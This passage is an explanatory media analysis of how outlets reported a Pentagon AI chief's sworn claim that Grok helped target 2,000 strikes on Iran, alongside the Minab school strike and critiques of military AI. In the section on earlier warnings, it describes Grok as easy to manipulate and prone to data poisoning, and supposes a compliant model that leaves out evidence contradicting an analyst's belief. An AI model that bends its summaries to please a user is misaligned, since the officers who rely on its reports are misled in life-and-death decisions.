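SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to the AP's request for comment and did not immediately respond to CNBC's. The AP added that the company had previously said, about the turbines, that it complied fully with the law. The Environmental Protection Agency referred the AP to the Justice Department. In a statement on Tuesday, the department described the Pentagon as one of many federal agencies that use AI and complained of "overly burdensome regulation". The AP quoted nothing about Iran from the statement.

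Neither Musk nor the Pentagon's press office is known to have commented on the strike stories, and no one is known to have corrected or fact-checked the missile headlines. The Pentagon had little incentive to object, because its AI chief had written the sentence as praise and a rebuttal would have meant explaining what Grok had actually done.

xAI did eventually describe the military's use of Grok, in court. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), the company filed a brief with a federal appeals court on 12 October in support of the government. It wrote that the American military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in an ongoing conflict, which it did not name. "Targeting" was Stanley's word too, and it is closer to The Washington Times' version than to "fire" or "launch". But xAI cited declarations already filed in the district court as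 its authority for the point. If Stanley's was among them, the company was repeating the Pentagon's account and not confirming it independently. The brief was also in the present tense, so it didn't establish which model Maven was using when the war began.

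## Gizmodo and other critics on who is responsible for AI-assisted killing

Commentators asked who is responsible for the deaths when software helps choose targets. The bluntest response was *Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, a short opinion essay on the technology site Gizmodo. The essay treats Stanley's statement as a warning of a future in which officials can have people killed and nobody takes the blame.

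### The argument in Gizmodo's essay

Without the insults, the essay argues roughly this:

1. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to make the US military an "AI-first" force.
2. The administration then adopted AI hastily, through Maven and now apparently Grok, "at tremendous cost". The essay's example of the cost is the school in Minab. It says officials blamed the strike there on outdated data that Claude had "used to order the strike".
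3. The administration expects AI to produce results "as exculpatory as they are deadly". It is therefore preparing the public for deaths that nobody can pin on the people in power.

Readers can check what Hegseth promised and what happened at the school, but the claim about the administration's motives is an inference, and the essay supports it with little beyond the disclosure itself and a post by Musk. After The Verge published an article calling Musk a killer, he replied that if he were one, its staff "would have been dead long ago". Gizmodo calls him a "keyboard warrior" who could never kill anyone in person but is helping to build machines that could do it for him. This is an insult and gives no information about how the Pentagon assigns responsibility.

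The inference also fits the events of the spring poorly. Stanley disclosed Grok's role in an exhibit to a pollution case, to claim credit for a success. If the administration had wanted a machine to blame, Minab was its best opportunity, because Claude was running in Maven and Hegseth had declared Claude's maker a supply chain risk the day before. But no senior official appears to have blamed Claude. The administration instead avoided responsibility through denial and delay. President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missile, and Hegseth said only that the military was investigating.

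Some of the essay's smaller facts are wrong too. It says the war "officially ended" on 15 June and that the fighting had stopped. But the United States bombed Iran again in July, and Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The essay also took Stanley's statement from The Independent, and it repeats both the claim that Grok was used to "fire" the munitions and the misquotation "at 2,000 distinct targets".

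Gizmodo concedes that "we don't (yet) know where Grok sent those 2,000 missiles". This weakens the essay's argument more than Gizmodo acknowledges, because the author could not connect Grok with a single death, and the one strike the essay describes in any detail involved a different company's model.

### What the "AI-first" strategy orders

Hegseth set out the policy in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Its main orders are:

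- **New models.** Stanley's office must arrange for the military to receive the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- **Contracts.** Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must include "any lawful use" language, so that suppliers cannot impose limits of their own.
- **Projects.** Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" must each give a first demonstration within six months. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.)
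- **Data.** Any part of the Pentagon that refuses Stanley's office access to data must justify the refusal within seven days.
- **Obstacles.** A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not set by statute.

A few days later, Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that the leading models would "very soon" be on every unclassified and classified network in the department (WYSU, 2026).

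The memo supports Gizmodo's charge of haste. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what people want from it. He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating blockers. He seems to have counted testing among the obstacles, because the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". But the grammar is ambiguous, and he may have meant clearing the way for tests.

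Gizmodo also used the word "haphazard", which fits less well because the plan has deadlines and monthly progress reports. Better evidence for that description came in October from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions as of February, the month the war began (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials also acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

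The memo probably contributed little to the opening strikes, because the bombing began 50 days after Hegseth signed it and Project Maven was already almost nine years old. The memo's influence is easier to see in the contracts, since "any lawful use" is essentially the condition that Anthropic refused and xAI accepted.

The memo barely addresses responsibility. It doesn't tell commanders to let software choose targets, and the law still limits what they may do. It requires "single accountable leaders" for the seven projects, but they are accountable for delivering them. The word "civilian" appears only in a count of Pentagon personnel. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon offered the reassurance that internal policy already restricts autonomous weapons. That reassurance is weaker than a law would be, because the new board could in principle waive an internal policy. Nothing in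 the memo suggests that Hegseth had this in mind.

### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. At least two missiles hit the school on the morning of 28 February. Survivors told Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, that this was about an hour and a half after the bombing began. The school had announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived. A Red Crescent doctor recalled that after the first missile, a teacher and the principal moved a group of pupils to the prayer room, an area the second missile also hit.

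Gizmodo's figure of 175 dead originally came from Iranian state media and was out of date by June. On 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County reduced the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its count is probably the most reliable, because its researchers sought independent sources for each name on the government's list. Shajarah Tayyebeh taught boys on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, though news reports often call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead.

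On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, which held the United States responsible. An American official told The Intercept (2026) that the cause was a "targeting error", in which the military mistook the school for part of the base. The fullest accounts of the error are The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) and a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Together, these reports suggest the following sequence:

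1. The building used to belong to the base. By early 2016 it had its own entrances and a wall separating it from the rest, and satellite images show a play area as early as 2017.
2. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no connection to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders.
3. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.
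4. Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.
5. Someone approved the target. One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory. A three-star commander usually gives such approval, but the newspaper could not establish who gave it here.

If this is right, the missiles hit the building the military meant to hit, but the military did not know it had become a school. Amnesty International (2026) also found evidence of direct hits on the school and 12 other structures in the base.

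Calling this failure "outdated data" is slightly misleading. The imagery was seven years old, according to the New York Times report that The Decoder cites, but images from 2019 should already have shown the wall and the playground. Someone must have misread them or trusted the old label without looking closely. The analyst's note shows that a careful person could spot the change at the time.

None of this comes from a published official report. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit (Associated Press, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon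 delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). By June, the furthest the government had gone was to say that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base, according to Airwars. Gizmodo wrote that the investigation had "confirmed" American responsibility, but only unnamed officials had said so.

### Whether Claude ordered the strike

The published evidence does not support Gizmodo's statement that Claude was used to order the strike. In the Maven demonstrations described earlier, a person picks the target and gives the order. Gizmodo's own March article, *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, had pointed to old targeting information as the likely cause.

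Maven, partly powered by Claude, suggested targets and ranked them by importance while the United States was planning the campaign, according to The Washington Post. The software could still have suggested the school, or moved it up the target list, because of the false entry in the database. Planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the newspaper's sources did not know whether the school was one of them. Central Command declined to discuss whether AI had played a part.

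But the building had probably been on a target list for years. The United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been a target. Albergotti (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base would have been a "deliberate target", meaning staff select it in advance and military lawyers review it. Like CBS News' source, Albergotti described a modest role for Claude, summarizing documents, and said the military was using AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

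Semafor's headline was too definite for mid-March, when the investigation was still under way and most sources were unnamed. But the accounts from March to July explain the strike without any error by a language model. Claude may have processed bad information about the school, but people supplied that information and approved the strike. There is no evidence that Grok was involved.

### Whether more AI could have prevented it

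Defenders of military AI can also cite Minab in its favor. Albergotti argued that software would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. A simple internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Computer vision can also compare old and new satellite images for changes, but staff currently request that comparison only after a human reviewer notices something odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software should automatically check every target against public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

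This is a good argument for building such a check, but it doesn't describe the system the military used in February. The military was already running the most advanced targeting software the United States had ever taken to war, but the school stayed on the list. A language model that reads a false database entry will repeat the error in its summary. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven at its start, told The Washington Post that supplying a model with "current and accurate data" is the biggest challenge. In this case, a working link between two databases might have been enough, without AI.

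The accuracy of Maven's image recognition is also in doubt. In Pentagon data from 2024, it was roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and it fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. The software has presumably improved since then. The figures also measure object recognition, which is a different skill from detecting that a naval building has become a school.

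Faster analysis can make strikes more accurate if commanders choose to use the time it saves to check each target more thoroughly. On 11 March Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that AI tools turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds". Commanders could also use that time to strike more targets, and the pace of the opening days suggests that they used much of it that way. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received an updated review, given the campaign's speed and scale. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

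### Earlier warnings about Grok

Federal officials had worried about Grok for months before the war. On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that several agencies doubted the safety and reliability of xAI's tools. Officials at the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, found the model overly compliant and easy to manipulate, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. Futurism reported that their concerns reached the head of the agency. Senator Warren's office (2026) said the National Security Agency had also raised concerns. The military had until recently preferred Claude, according to the Journal's account as reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

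Another warning concerned data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by adding false or biased material to its training data. Warren quoted the Journal's report that Grok was more susceptible to this than other models, according to people who had reviewed it "in the government setting". This warning is more relevant than most criticism of the public chatbot because it suggests that at least one weakness carried over to government use. However, the reviewers were anonymous and did not publish their tests.

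These faults would matter even if Grok only summarized reports. Suppose an analyst already believes a building is a naval depot and asks the model to collect the evidence. An overly compliant model might stress what supports the analyst's belief and leave out the rest. The officer who approves the strike would read a clear, plausible summary with no sign that anything was missing. Nobody has shown that this happened in Iran.

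Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted the government to stop using Grok altogether. More than 30 organizations signed its third letter to the White House budget office, in February. Public Citizen's J.B. Branch made the legal case in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*. He argued that federal guidance tells agencies to suspend an AI system when new evidence reveals risks they can't adequately reduce, and that Grok had just produced sexualized images of women and children on a large scale. Branch answered the objection that every language model has flaws by saying that problems elsewhere "do not excuse failures here".

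Branch argues persuasively that the government had the power to pause and review Grok, and that the image scandal was a good reason to do so. But such images reveal little about how well a model reads intelligence reports. Judging that would require the Pentagon to publish tests of the Grok Gov Model on the kind of work it does in Maven.

### If a person approved every strike

Cooper said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". According to the Post, every target needs legal review and a commander's approval, whether or not AI proposed it. Amir Husain, who co-wrote a book on AI in war, told Angelo that "the laws of armed conflict require us to blame the person", whatever the level of automation.

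If the military followed this process for all 2,000 targets, then software did not order any of the strikes, and in principle somebody is answerable for each one. Gizmodo's argument is wrong if taken literally, but much of the criticism still holds.

**Approval may be a weak safeguard.** Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine even when their job is to correct it. Her example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had labeled the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the label. At Minab, by contrast, the reviewers probably saw nothing to contradict the label, because the analyst's note was in another system. Human approval protects against these problems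 only if the person has the time and information to disagree. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September.

**AI can change who really decides.** Luke Moffett and Jessica Dorsey, whose analysis The Debrief quoted, argue that rapid target generation adds "layers of abstraction between decision-makers and the consequences of their actions". Annett and Giordano, writing for the military's own National Defense University, raised a similar concern, saying that bringing models such as Grok onto military networks amounts to "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority". Both arguments apply even when an officer makes the final decision, because an officer who approves targets from a short list may never learn what the software left out.

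**The law may not punish anyone.** Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) both concluded that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions at Minab. International law requires those precautions of people who plan attacks, so an honest mistake about the building doesn't settle whether the strike was lawful. But Crootof points out that criminal liability depends on willful conduct, and that victims of accidents in war have no reliable route to compensation. She proposes creating one, partly to give governments a reason to learn from their mistakes. The gap she describes is older than military AI, so Gizmodo's world in which no human is to blame resembles the one that already existed. In Afghanistan, American strikes killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. The government called both outcomes tragic.

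**Officials removed people whose job was to prevent such mistakes.** In 2022 the Pentagon began a program to reduce civilian harm, and it hired about 166 people for it, according to Crootof. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. The Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). These reports support Gizmodo's worry much better than anything in its essay. They also undercut the conclusion that nobody could be to blame, because identifiable officials made these decisions.

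Other critics' complaints depend less, or not at all, on who approved the strikes. Common Dreams objected mainly to secrecy and to the war itself, which it called illegal. It noted that House Democrats had asked in March about AI's role in "making legal determinations" as well as in selecting targets. That question matters even if a person approves every strike, because a lawyer who relies on a model's summary of the facts has the same problem as the commander. The New Republic's complaint, judging by its headline, was that Grok is a bad product. Human approval addresses that complaint only if the reviewers can catch Grok's errors.

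Sheera's article in Novara Media focused on Musk, the people killed in Iran, and the residents of northern Mississippi who live near his turbines. She wrote that the campaign had killed "thousands of civilians", but the toll she cited, nearly 3,500 dead by 5 May according to an Iranian foundation, does not separate civilians from soldiers. She objected to the government protecting a billionaire's power plant because his software is useful in war, and that objection would apply even if Grok had never made a mistake.

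## How the story was told in Turkey, Greece, India and elsewhere

Outside the United States and Britain, many readers learned of the disclosure from AFP's report of 17 June, which newspapers from Kenya to India ran almost word for word. Several outlets that wrote their own versions based them on AFP's report or The Independent's. The verb in a headline usually depended on which of the two reports an editor had read. In Pakistan, for example, some outlets reported that Grok "was used in strikes" and another that the Pentagon had used it "to fire missiles". National politics had more effect on what outlets called the war and what background they added.

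### One AFP report in seven countries

Geo News in Pakistan and Citizen Digital in Kenya posted AFP's text within three minutes of each other, shortly before 1 a.m. on Wednesday in Washington. The Express Tribune and Dawn also ran it in Pakistan, as did Hürriyet Daily News in Turkey, Deccan Chronicle in India, Arab News in Saudi Arabia and Oman Observer. L'Orient Today in Lebanon ran it under the headline *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran*. A news agency's subscribers may cut its articles and write their own headlines, but these nine versions all came from the same reporting and do not corroborate one another.

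AFP's report was a fairly good source to copy. Its headline attributed the claim to the US government and did not specify what Grok did. But AFP shortened Stanley's central sentence. He had written that "MSS frontier workflows" enabled the strikes. AFP's text, which Space War also carries, instead credits "The project's Maven Smart Systems (MSS)", and the praise for Grok follows in a separate sentence. Readers could therefore see that Stanley credited Maven with the 2,000 targets and Grok with the efficiency, but AFP had left out "frontier workflows", the only words in that clause that point to a language model.

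L'Orient Today then moved the quotation into a subheading and changed the subject again, to "Grok's Maven Smart Systems". An editor probably noticed that "the project" made no sense without the paragraph before it and replaced it with the wrong name. Grok runs in Palantir's Maven, so the subheading has the relationship backwards. It also rules out the possibility that another model did the work, although AFP's article mentioned that Claude had powered Maven at first.

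Other editors gave different parts of the text the second-most prominent place on the page:

- Geo News chose Stanley's statement that Grok was already in use within Project Maven.
- Deccan Chronicle chose the gas turbines and the lawsuit.
- The Express Tribune chose Claude, writing that the targeting program "is initially powered by" Anthropic's model. The tense is wrong, but this subheading gave readers a reason to ask which model had been running during the strikes.

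Hürriyet Daily News made small cuts, such as removing the word "trillionaire's" from the description of Musk's company. A larger difference is in its account of the lawsuit, which reports that xAI was accused of running turbines without permits but lacks the NAACP's statement, printed in Arab News and Oman Observer, that the turbines pollute majority-Black neighborhoods. Either an editor cut that sentence or AFP had sent out a shorter text. Hürriyet did report that more than 600 Google employees had demanded that their company keep its AI out of classified military work.

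Subscribers that ran AFP's story also repeated its omissions. AFP did not mention that Stanley had given no dates, and it did not say who had approved the strikes or how many people they had killed. Sheera and Middle East Eye pointed out the missing dates, but they were writing their own articles. A newspaper in Nairobi or Muscat that bought AFP's story was unlikely to have anyone reading court filings from Mississippi.

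### Turkey and the difference between "claimed" and "announced"

Two Turkish-language sites treated the same statement very differently in their choice of verbs. Haber7's *Elon Musk'ın Grok'u İran saldırılarında aktif rol oynadı* (2026) ("Elon Musk's Grok played an active role in the Iran attacks") is a photo gallery with a short text for each picture, and it credits The Independent. In the first text, a senior Pentagon official *öne sürdü* ("asserted") that the military had used Grok in attacks on Iran. In the second, Stanley *iddia etti* ("claimed") that xAI's model had taken an active role in American national security and military operations.

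Journalists use both verbs to report a statement without vouching for it. *Öne sürmek* literally means "to put forward" and is close to "assert". *İddia etmek* means "to claim" or, in a crime report, "to allege". "Claimed" is the better translation here because "alleged" often suggests an accusation of wrongdoing in English, and Stanley wasn't accusing anyone.

Haberler's *Pentagon* (2026) instead used *açıkladı* ("announced", "disclosed" or "explained"), the usual Turkish verb for ministry statements and official figures. The verb presents what follows as information. In Haberler's summary, the US Defense Department announced that Grok had become part of military systems and had helped direct munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

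Haber7's verbs fit the evidence better, because the statement came from one official who was helping one side in a lawsuit, and no second source has confirmed it. Haber7 was also more accurate than The Independent, whose headline had the Pentagon "admitting" something Stanley had volunteered. Haberler made only a small error in naming the Pentagon, since Stanley swore the statement as its AI chief, but the Pentagon made no announcement and it was the Justice Department that attached his declaration to a motion.

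Haberler is the more cautious of the two sites in its headline, the reverse of how they compare in the text. Haber7 dropped "claimed" from its headline and wrote that Grok *oynadı*, "played", an active role. (Turkish has another past-tense ending, *-mış*, for secondhand information, but news headlines seldom use it.) Haber7 also tied the "active role" to the attacks on Iran in its headline, while its text refers to American military operations in general. Haberler kept the attribution in its headline, which translates as "Pentagon: Elon Musk's AI System Was Used in Iran Attacks". It also wrote *mühimmat*, the correct word for munitions, which The Independent had changed to missiles. Its weakness is the word "direct", which is more specific than Stanley's "deploy" and suggests that Grok helped steer the weapons.

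### India's rewrites and The Bridge Chronicle's explainer

*Elon Musk's Grok AI Used In US Military Operations Against Iran* (Rana, 2026), published by the Indian news site Oneindia, is among the more careful versions. The full headline identifies a court filing as the source, and the summary describes Grok only as having "played a role" in operations linked to Iran.

Moneycontrol Hindi's *96 घंटे में 2000 बम* (2026) has a much more sensational headline, which translates as "2,000 bombs in 96 hours... Musk's Grok AI wreaked havoc in Iran! Uproar over this Pentagon revelation". The headline presents Grok as causing the damage, but in the summary below it, the US military drops the bombs with the help of "this dangerous AI tool", which is much closer to what Stanley wrote. The word "bombs" is a guess, as "missiles" was elsewhere.

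Both articles' keywords cover the lawsuit, Anthropic's lost contract and SpaceX, the main points of AFP's background, so both writers probably worked from AFP. If so, one headline is cautious and the other loud because of the editors' choices, not because either paper had new information about Grok.

The Bridge Chronicle's longer explainer, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped the US Fire Over 2,000 Missiles*, appears to answer the question that Stanley left open. It reports, citing the Pentagon, that Grok analyzed battlefield data and suggested targets, and that human commanders always made the final decisions. The table compares these details with the passages of Stanley's declaration that other outlets have published, including the list of uses that Fields quoted.

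| What The Bridge Chronicle reported | Nearest passage from Stanley | Similar reports from the spring |
|---|---|---|
| Grok made lists of priority targets and suggested the order of strikes | "Targeting", with no details | The Washington Post reported that Maven, partly powered by Claude, suggested and ranked targets |
| Grok analyzed radar data, satellite images and messages | "Report synthesis and generation" | CSIS listed radar, images and intercepted signals among the data that Maven brings together |
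| Grok predicted how Iran might respond to each strike | "Red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning" | The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude to simulate battle scenarios |
| Grok did days of analysts' work in a few hours | "Greatly increased operational efficiency", with no figures | Admiral Cooper said AI tools turned hours or days of work into seconds |
| Commanders always made the final decisions | Nothing | Cooper said humans would always make the final decisions |

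Almost everything in the left-hand column resembles earlier statements by officials or reporters about Maven, Claude or military AI in general. The Bridge Chronicle, or another source before it, may have added Grok's name to that older material. Stanley's list of uses is consistent with most of these details but does not confirm them.

The filing doesn't support the claim about human control either. eWeek was right that the documents did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself, but that doesn't show that people made every decision. The claim is still probably true in the narrow sense that an officer approved each strike. The Washington Post reported that every target needs a commander's approval, and in demonstrations of Maven a person gave the order. But nobody outside the military can know that this is "always" the case, and The Bridge Chronicle should have named a source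 for saying so. It also wrote that Grok had a "direct role in targeting decisions", so even by its own account, a commander's approval would not show how much the software had influenced the choice.

Other parts of the explainer make it hard to rely on:

- It describes 2,000 strikes as "significantly larger than most publicly reported figures" from the war. In fact Cooper had announced almost the same number on 4 March.
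- It links the choice of Grok to the Replicator Initiative, a Pentagon program best known for trying to field large numbers of cheap drones. It does not explain the connection.
- It cites "defence officials cited in multiple reports" on Grok's speed in combining intelligence feeds, without naming an official or a report.
- It reports that the Pentagon will publish a full review of AI's role in the Iran campaign later in the year. It gives no source for the promise, which neither AFP nor RT mentioned.

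To its credit, the explainer mentioned the human decision near the top, while much of the other coverage left it out. It also presented both the concerns about accountability and the argument that such software can spare civilians by making targeting more precise. AFP included neither. However, AFP's readers could trace most of its account of the military claim to a court document, whereas readers of The Bridge Chronicle's more detailed story can't check its details.

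### Cyprus, Italy, Pakistan and Russia at second hand

In Greek-speaking Cyprus, SigmaLive's *Pentagon report ties Grok AI to strikes in Iran* tells the story in English. It credits AFP's reading of the filing, as reported by Le Monde. The verb "ties" is suitably vague, but "Pentagon report" is wrong, because the source was a Justice Department brief with a Pentagon official's statement attached. A reader might think the military had studied Grok's performance and published the results. The article's web address includes "allegedly", which the headline omits, so an editor may have started with a more guarded version.

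The Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore also worked from AFP. Its English headline, *The Pentagon confirms that Musk's Grok was used in attacks against Tehran*, has two problems. "Confirms" implies that Grok's use had already been reported, but the spring's reports were about Claude. "Tehran" is presumably shorthand for Iran, but it can be read as the city, and Stanley named no locations. The page is labelled "Translated by AI", so the software may have chosen some of these words. The subheading is better than most because it explains that the military uses "a tool derived from Grok", a distinction lost when a headline mentions only Musk's chatbot.

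Dunya News' *Pentagon used Elon Musk's Grok AI to fire missiles at Iran* (2026) appeared in Pakistan on 19 June, two days after the three AFP copies there. Its wording is close to that of The Independent, whose summary the Malaysian news app Newswav had republished on the Wednesday. Dunya News described the chatbot as one of three "products" equipped for critical operations in top-secret settings. RT paraphrased the same passage but counted companies, calling xAI one of three "enterprise providers". The difference matters for Stanley's argument about scarcity because he separately counted four capable models.

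The longest chain of attribution may be in Russia. Lenta.ru's *Нейросеть Маска помогла США при ударах по Ирану* (2026), or "Musk's neural network helped the US in strikes on Iran", openly credits the German magazine Der Spiegel, which was reporting on an American court document. "Helped" is a fair verb, but counting Der Spiegel and Lenta.ru as two confirmations would count one report twice.

### Outlets from countries with a stake in the war

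Press TV, run by Iran's state broadcaster, made a milder claim about Grok than many Western headlines did, despite its obvious interest in a story about an American billionaire's software helping to bomb Iran. *US military used Elon Musk's Grok AI in aerial assaults on Iran* (2026) presents the US military as the attacker and Grok as something it used, and the headline names the Pentagon as the source. The article's hostility is in its summary, which calls the conflict "the US-Israeli war of aggression against Iran". That is a legal accusation as well as an insult, because international law treats aggression as a crime.

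In Israel, which fought on the American side, the popular news site Walla made almost the same claim in a story filed under technology. The headline of Walla's *נחשף* ("Revealed", 2026) continues "Elon Musk's artificial intelligence was used in strikes against Iran". The summary describes Grok as already part of the Pentagon's program for marking and attacking targets and attributes the revelation to the Justice Department, much as AFP did.

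Press TV and Walla had opposite interests in the war, but both chose the verb "used". Press TV had little need to exaggerate, since the Pentagon's own AI chief had supplied the claim. The Independent, with no comparable stake, went further and described Grok as launching strikes. State control is therefore a poor guide to how accurately an outlet described Stanley's sworn statement, though it is a better guide to the language surrounding that description.

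RT, which the Russian government funds and controls, shows the same mixture. It called Grok "an integral part of America's war machine", but it gave more detail about the declaration than AFP did. It quoted Stanley's clause more fully, keeping the words "MSS frontier workflows", and reported his comparison of data centers with munitions factories.

RT mostly added material about the companies. It quoted Palantir's marketing of an "AI-powered kill chain" and a remark by its chief executive, Alex Karp, that the company exists to "scare enemies, and on occasion, kill them". These quotations suit a Russian broadcaster's view of American power, but the words are Palantir's and Karp's own. RT was less careful about the Minab school. It said nearly 160 "young schoolgirls" died there, but that is roughly the total toll, which included boys and adults.

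Whatever its motives, RT added a useful detail. It reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said the reported use of AI in the Minab strike did not necessarily cross his company's "red lines", because a human made the final decision. The Bridge Chronicle's version has no named person speaking about human control. But Amodei was talking about Claude rather than Grok, and his company benefits if the responsibility lies with an officer.

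RT also reported that Google and Anthropic had signed multibillion-dollar agreements to rent computing capacity from Musk's company. These agreements bear on Stanley's warning that the Pentagon might need Colossus 2 in an emergency. If its contracts allow it, the company may be able to reassign some of the rented computers to the military, and could then meet a sudden demand without needing every turbine in Southaven. RT did not make this argument or specify which data centers the agreements covered, so the agreements raise a question about Stanley's warning but don't refute it.

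The Iran Herald republished RT's article. Its name sounds like that of an Iranian newspaper, but its pages link to the Midwest Radio Network and it credits RT. Someone looking for Iranian reaction could easily mistake the Russian article for an Iranian one.

Saudi Arabia and its allies accused Qatar in 2017 of funding Middle East Eye, a London-based site, which denied it. Any funder's influence is hard to find in this story. The site called the conflict a joint US-Israeli war on Iran, which identifies who was fighting without making Press TV's accusation. Its headline, that the United States used Grok "to deploy 2,000 munitions", kept Stanley's verb and noun. That wording and the point about missing dates make its report the most faithful of those from outlets that specialize in the region.

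### How many newsrooms had seen the declaration

Far fewer journalists had examined the evidence than the number of headlines suggests. The table sorts 23 outlets by what they published. Where an outlet did not name its source, its wording or choice of background details suggests one.

| What the outlet published | Outlets |
|---|---|
| AFP's text, lightly edited | Arab News, Citizen Digital, Dawn, Deccan Chronicle, Geo News, Hürriyet Daily News, L'Orient Today, Oman Observer, The Express Tribune |
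| A rewrite of AFP | Il Sole 24 Ore, SigmaLive; probably Moneycontrol Hindi, Oneindia and Walla |
| A rewrite of another outlet's story | Haber7, Lenta.ru; probably Dunya News |
| A report quoting more of the declaration than AFP did | Middle East Eye, RT |
| Comment | The Next Web |
| A report whose source is unclear | Haberler, Press TV, The Bridge Chronicle |

In *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*, a comment piece published by the European technology site The Next Web on 17 June, Stanciuc (2026) set the strikes beside the claim that the data center is too vital to switch off, and wrote that both "should alarm us". Her headline puts "national security" in quotation marks but states Grok's part in the strikes as fact. She doubted the government's legal excuse but accepted its military boast, although both came from the same filing and served the same purpose. Readers can find her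 argument persuasive without treating it as further evidence that Grok was used.

Only AFP, RT and Middle East Eye show clear signs of having worked from the court documents. Their reports are enough to establish what Stanley wrote, but not that he was right. None of the three cited a second official, a Maven user or a record showing that Grok was used during the 96 hours, so the foreign coverage rested on Stanley's statement alone.

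## Pope Leo's warnings and the commentary that set them against the strikes

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter titled *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on 25 May, three weeks before the Justice Department filed Stanley's statement. It therefore can't be a response to the news about Grok, and its four paragraphs on weapons and AI name no country, company or war. But they contrast sharply with Stanley's use of 2,000 targets in 96 hours as proof of efficiency.

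The contrast is only partly fair. The pope wants states to ban autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. Stanley described software inside a targeting system in which, as far as outsiders can tell, people give the orders. But the pope also set conditions for military AI in general, and some of them apply to what Stanley described.

### What the pope wrote about AI in war

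When he presented the encyclical, Leo said that AI was "dramatically changing how war is waged", according to the Holy See Press Office's text (2026). He also said that AI "needs to be disarmed", a phrase he has repeated since. Maryann Cusimano Love quotes the passage in the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026). The pope meant more than taking AI out of weapons. He compared AI to nuclear energy, which can serve everyone, and wanted AI freed from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

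Pope Leo's view of military AI depends on his view of war. In paragraph 192 he calls "just war" theory, the Church's traditional account of when war is morally justified, "now outdated". He objects that people have too often used it to justify any kind of war. He still accepts the right to self-defense "in the strictest sense".

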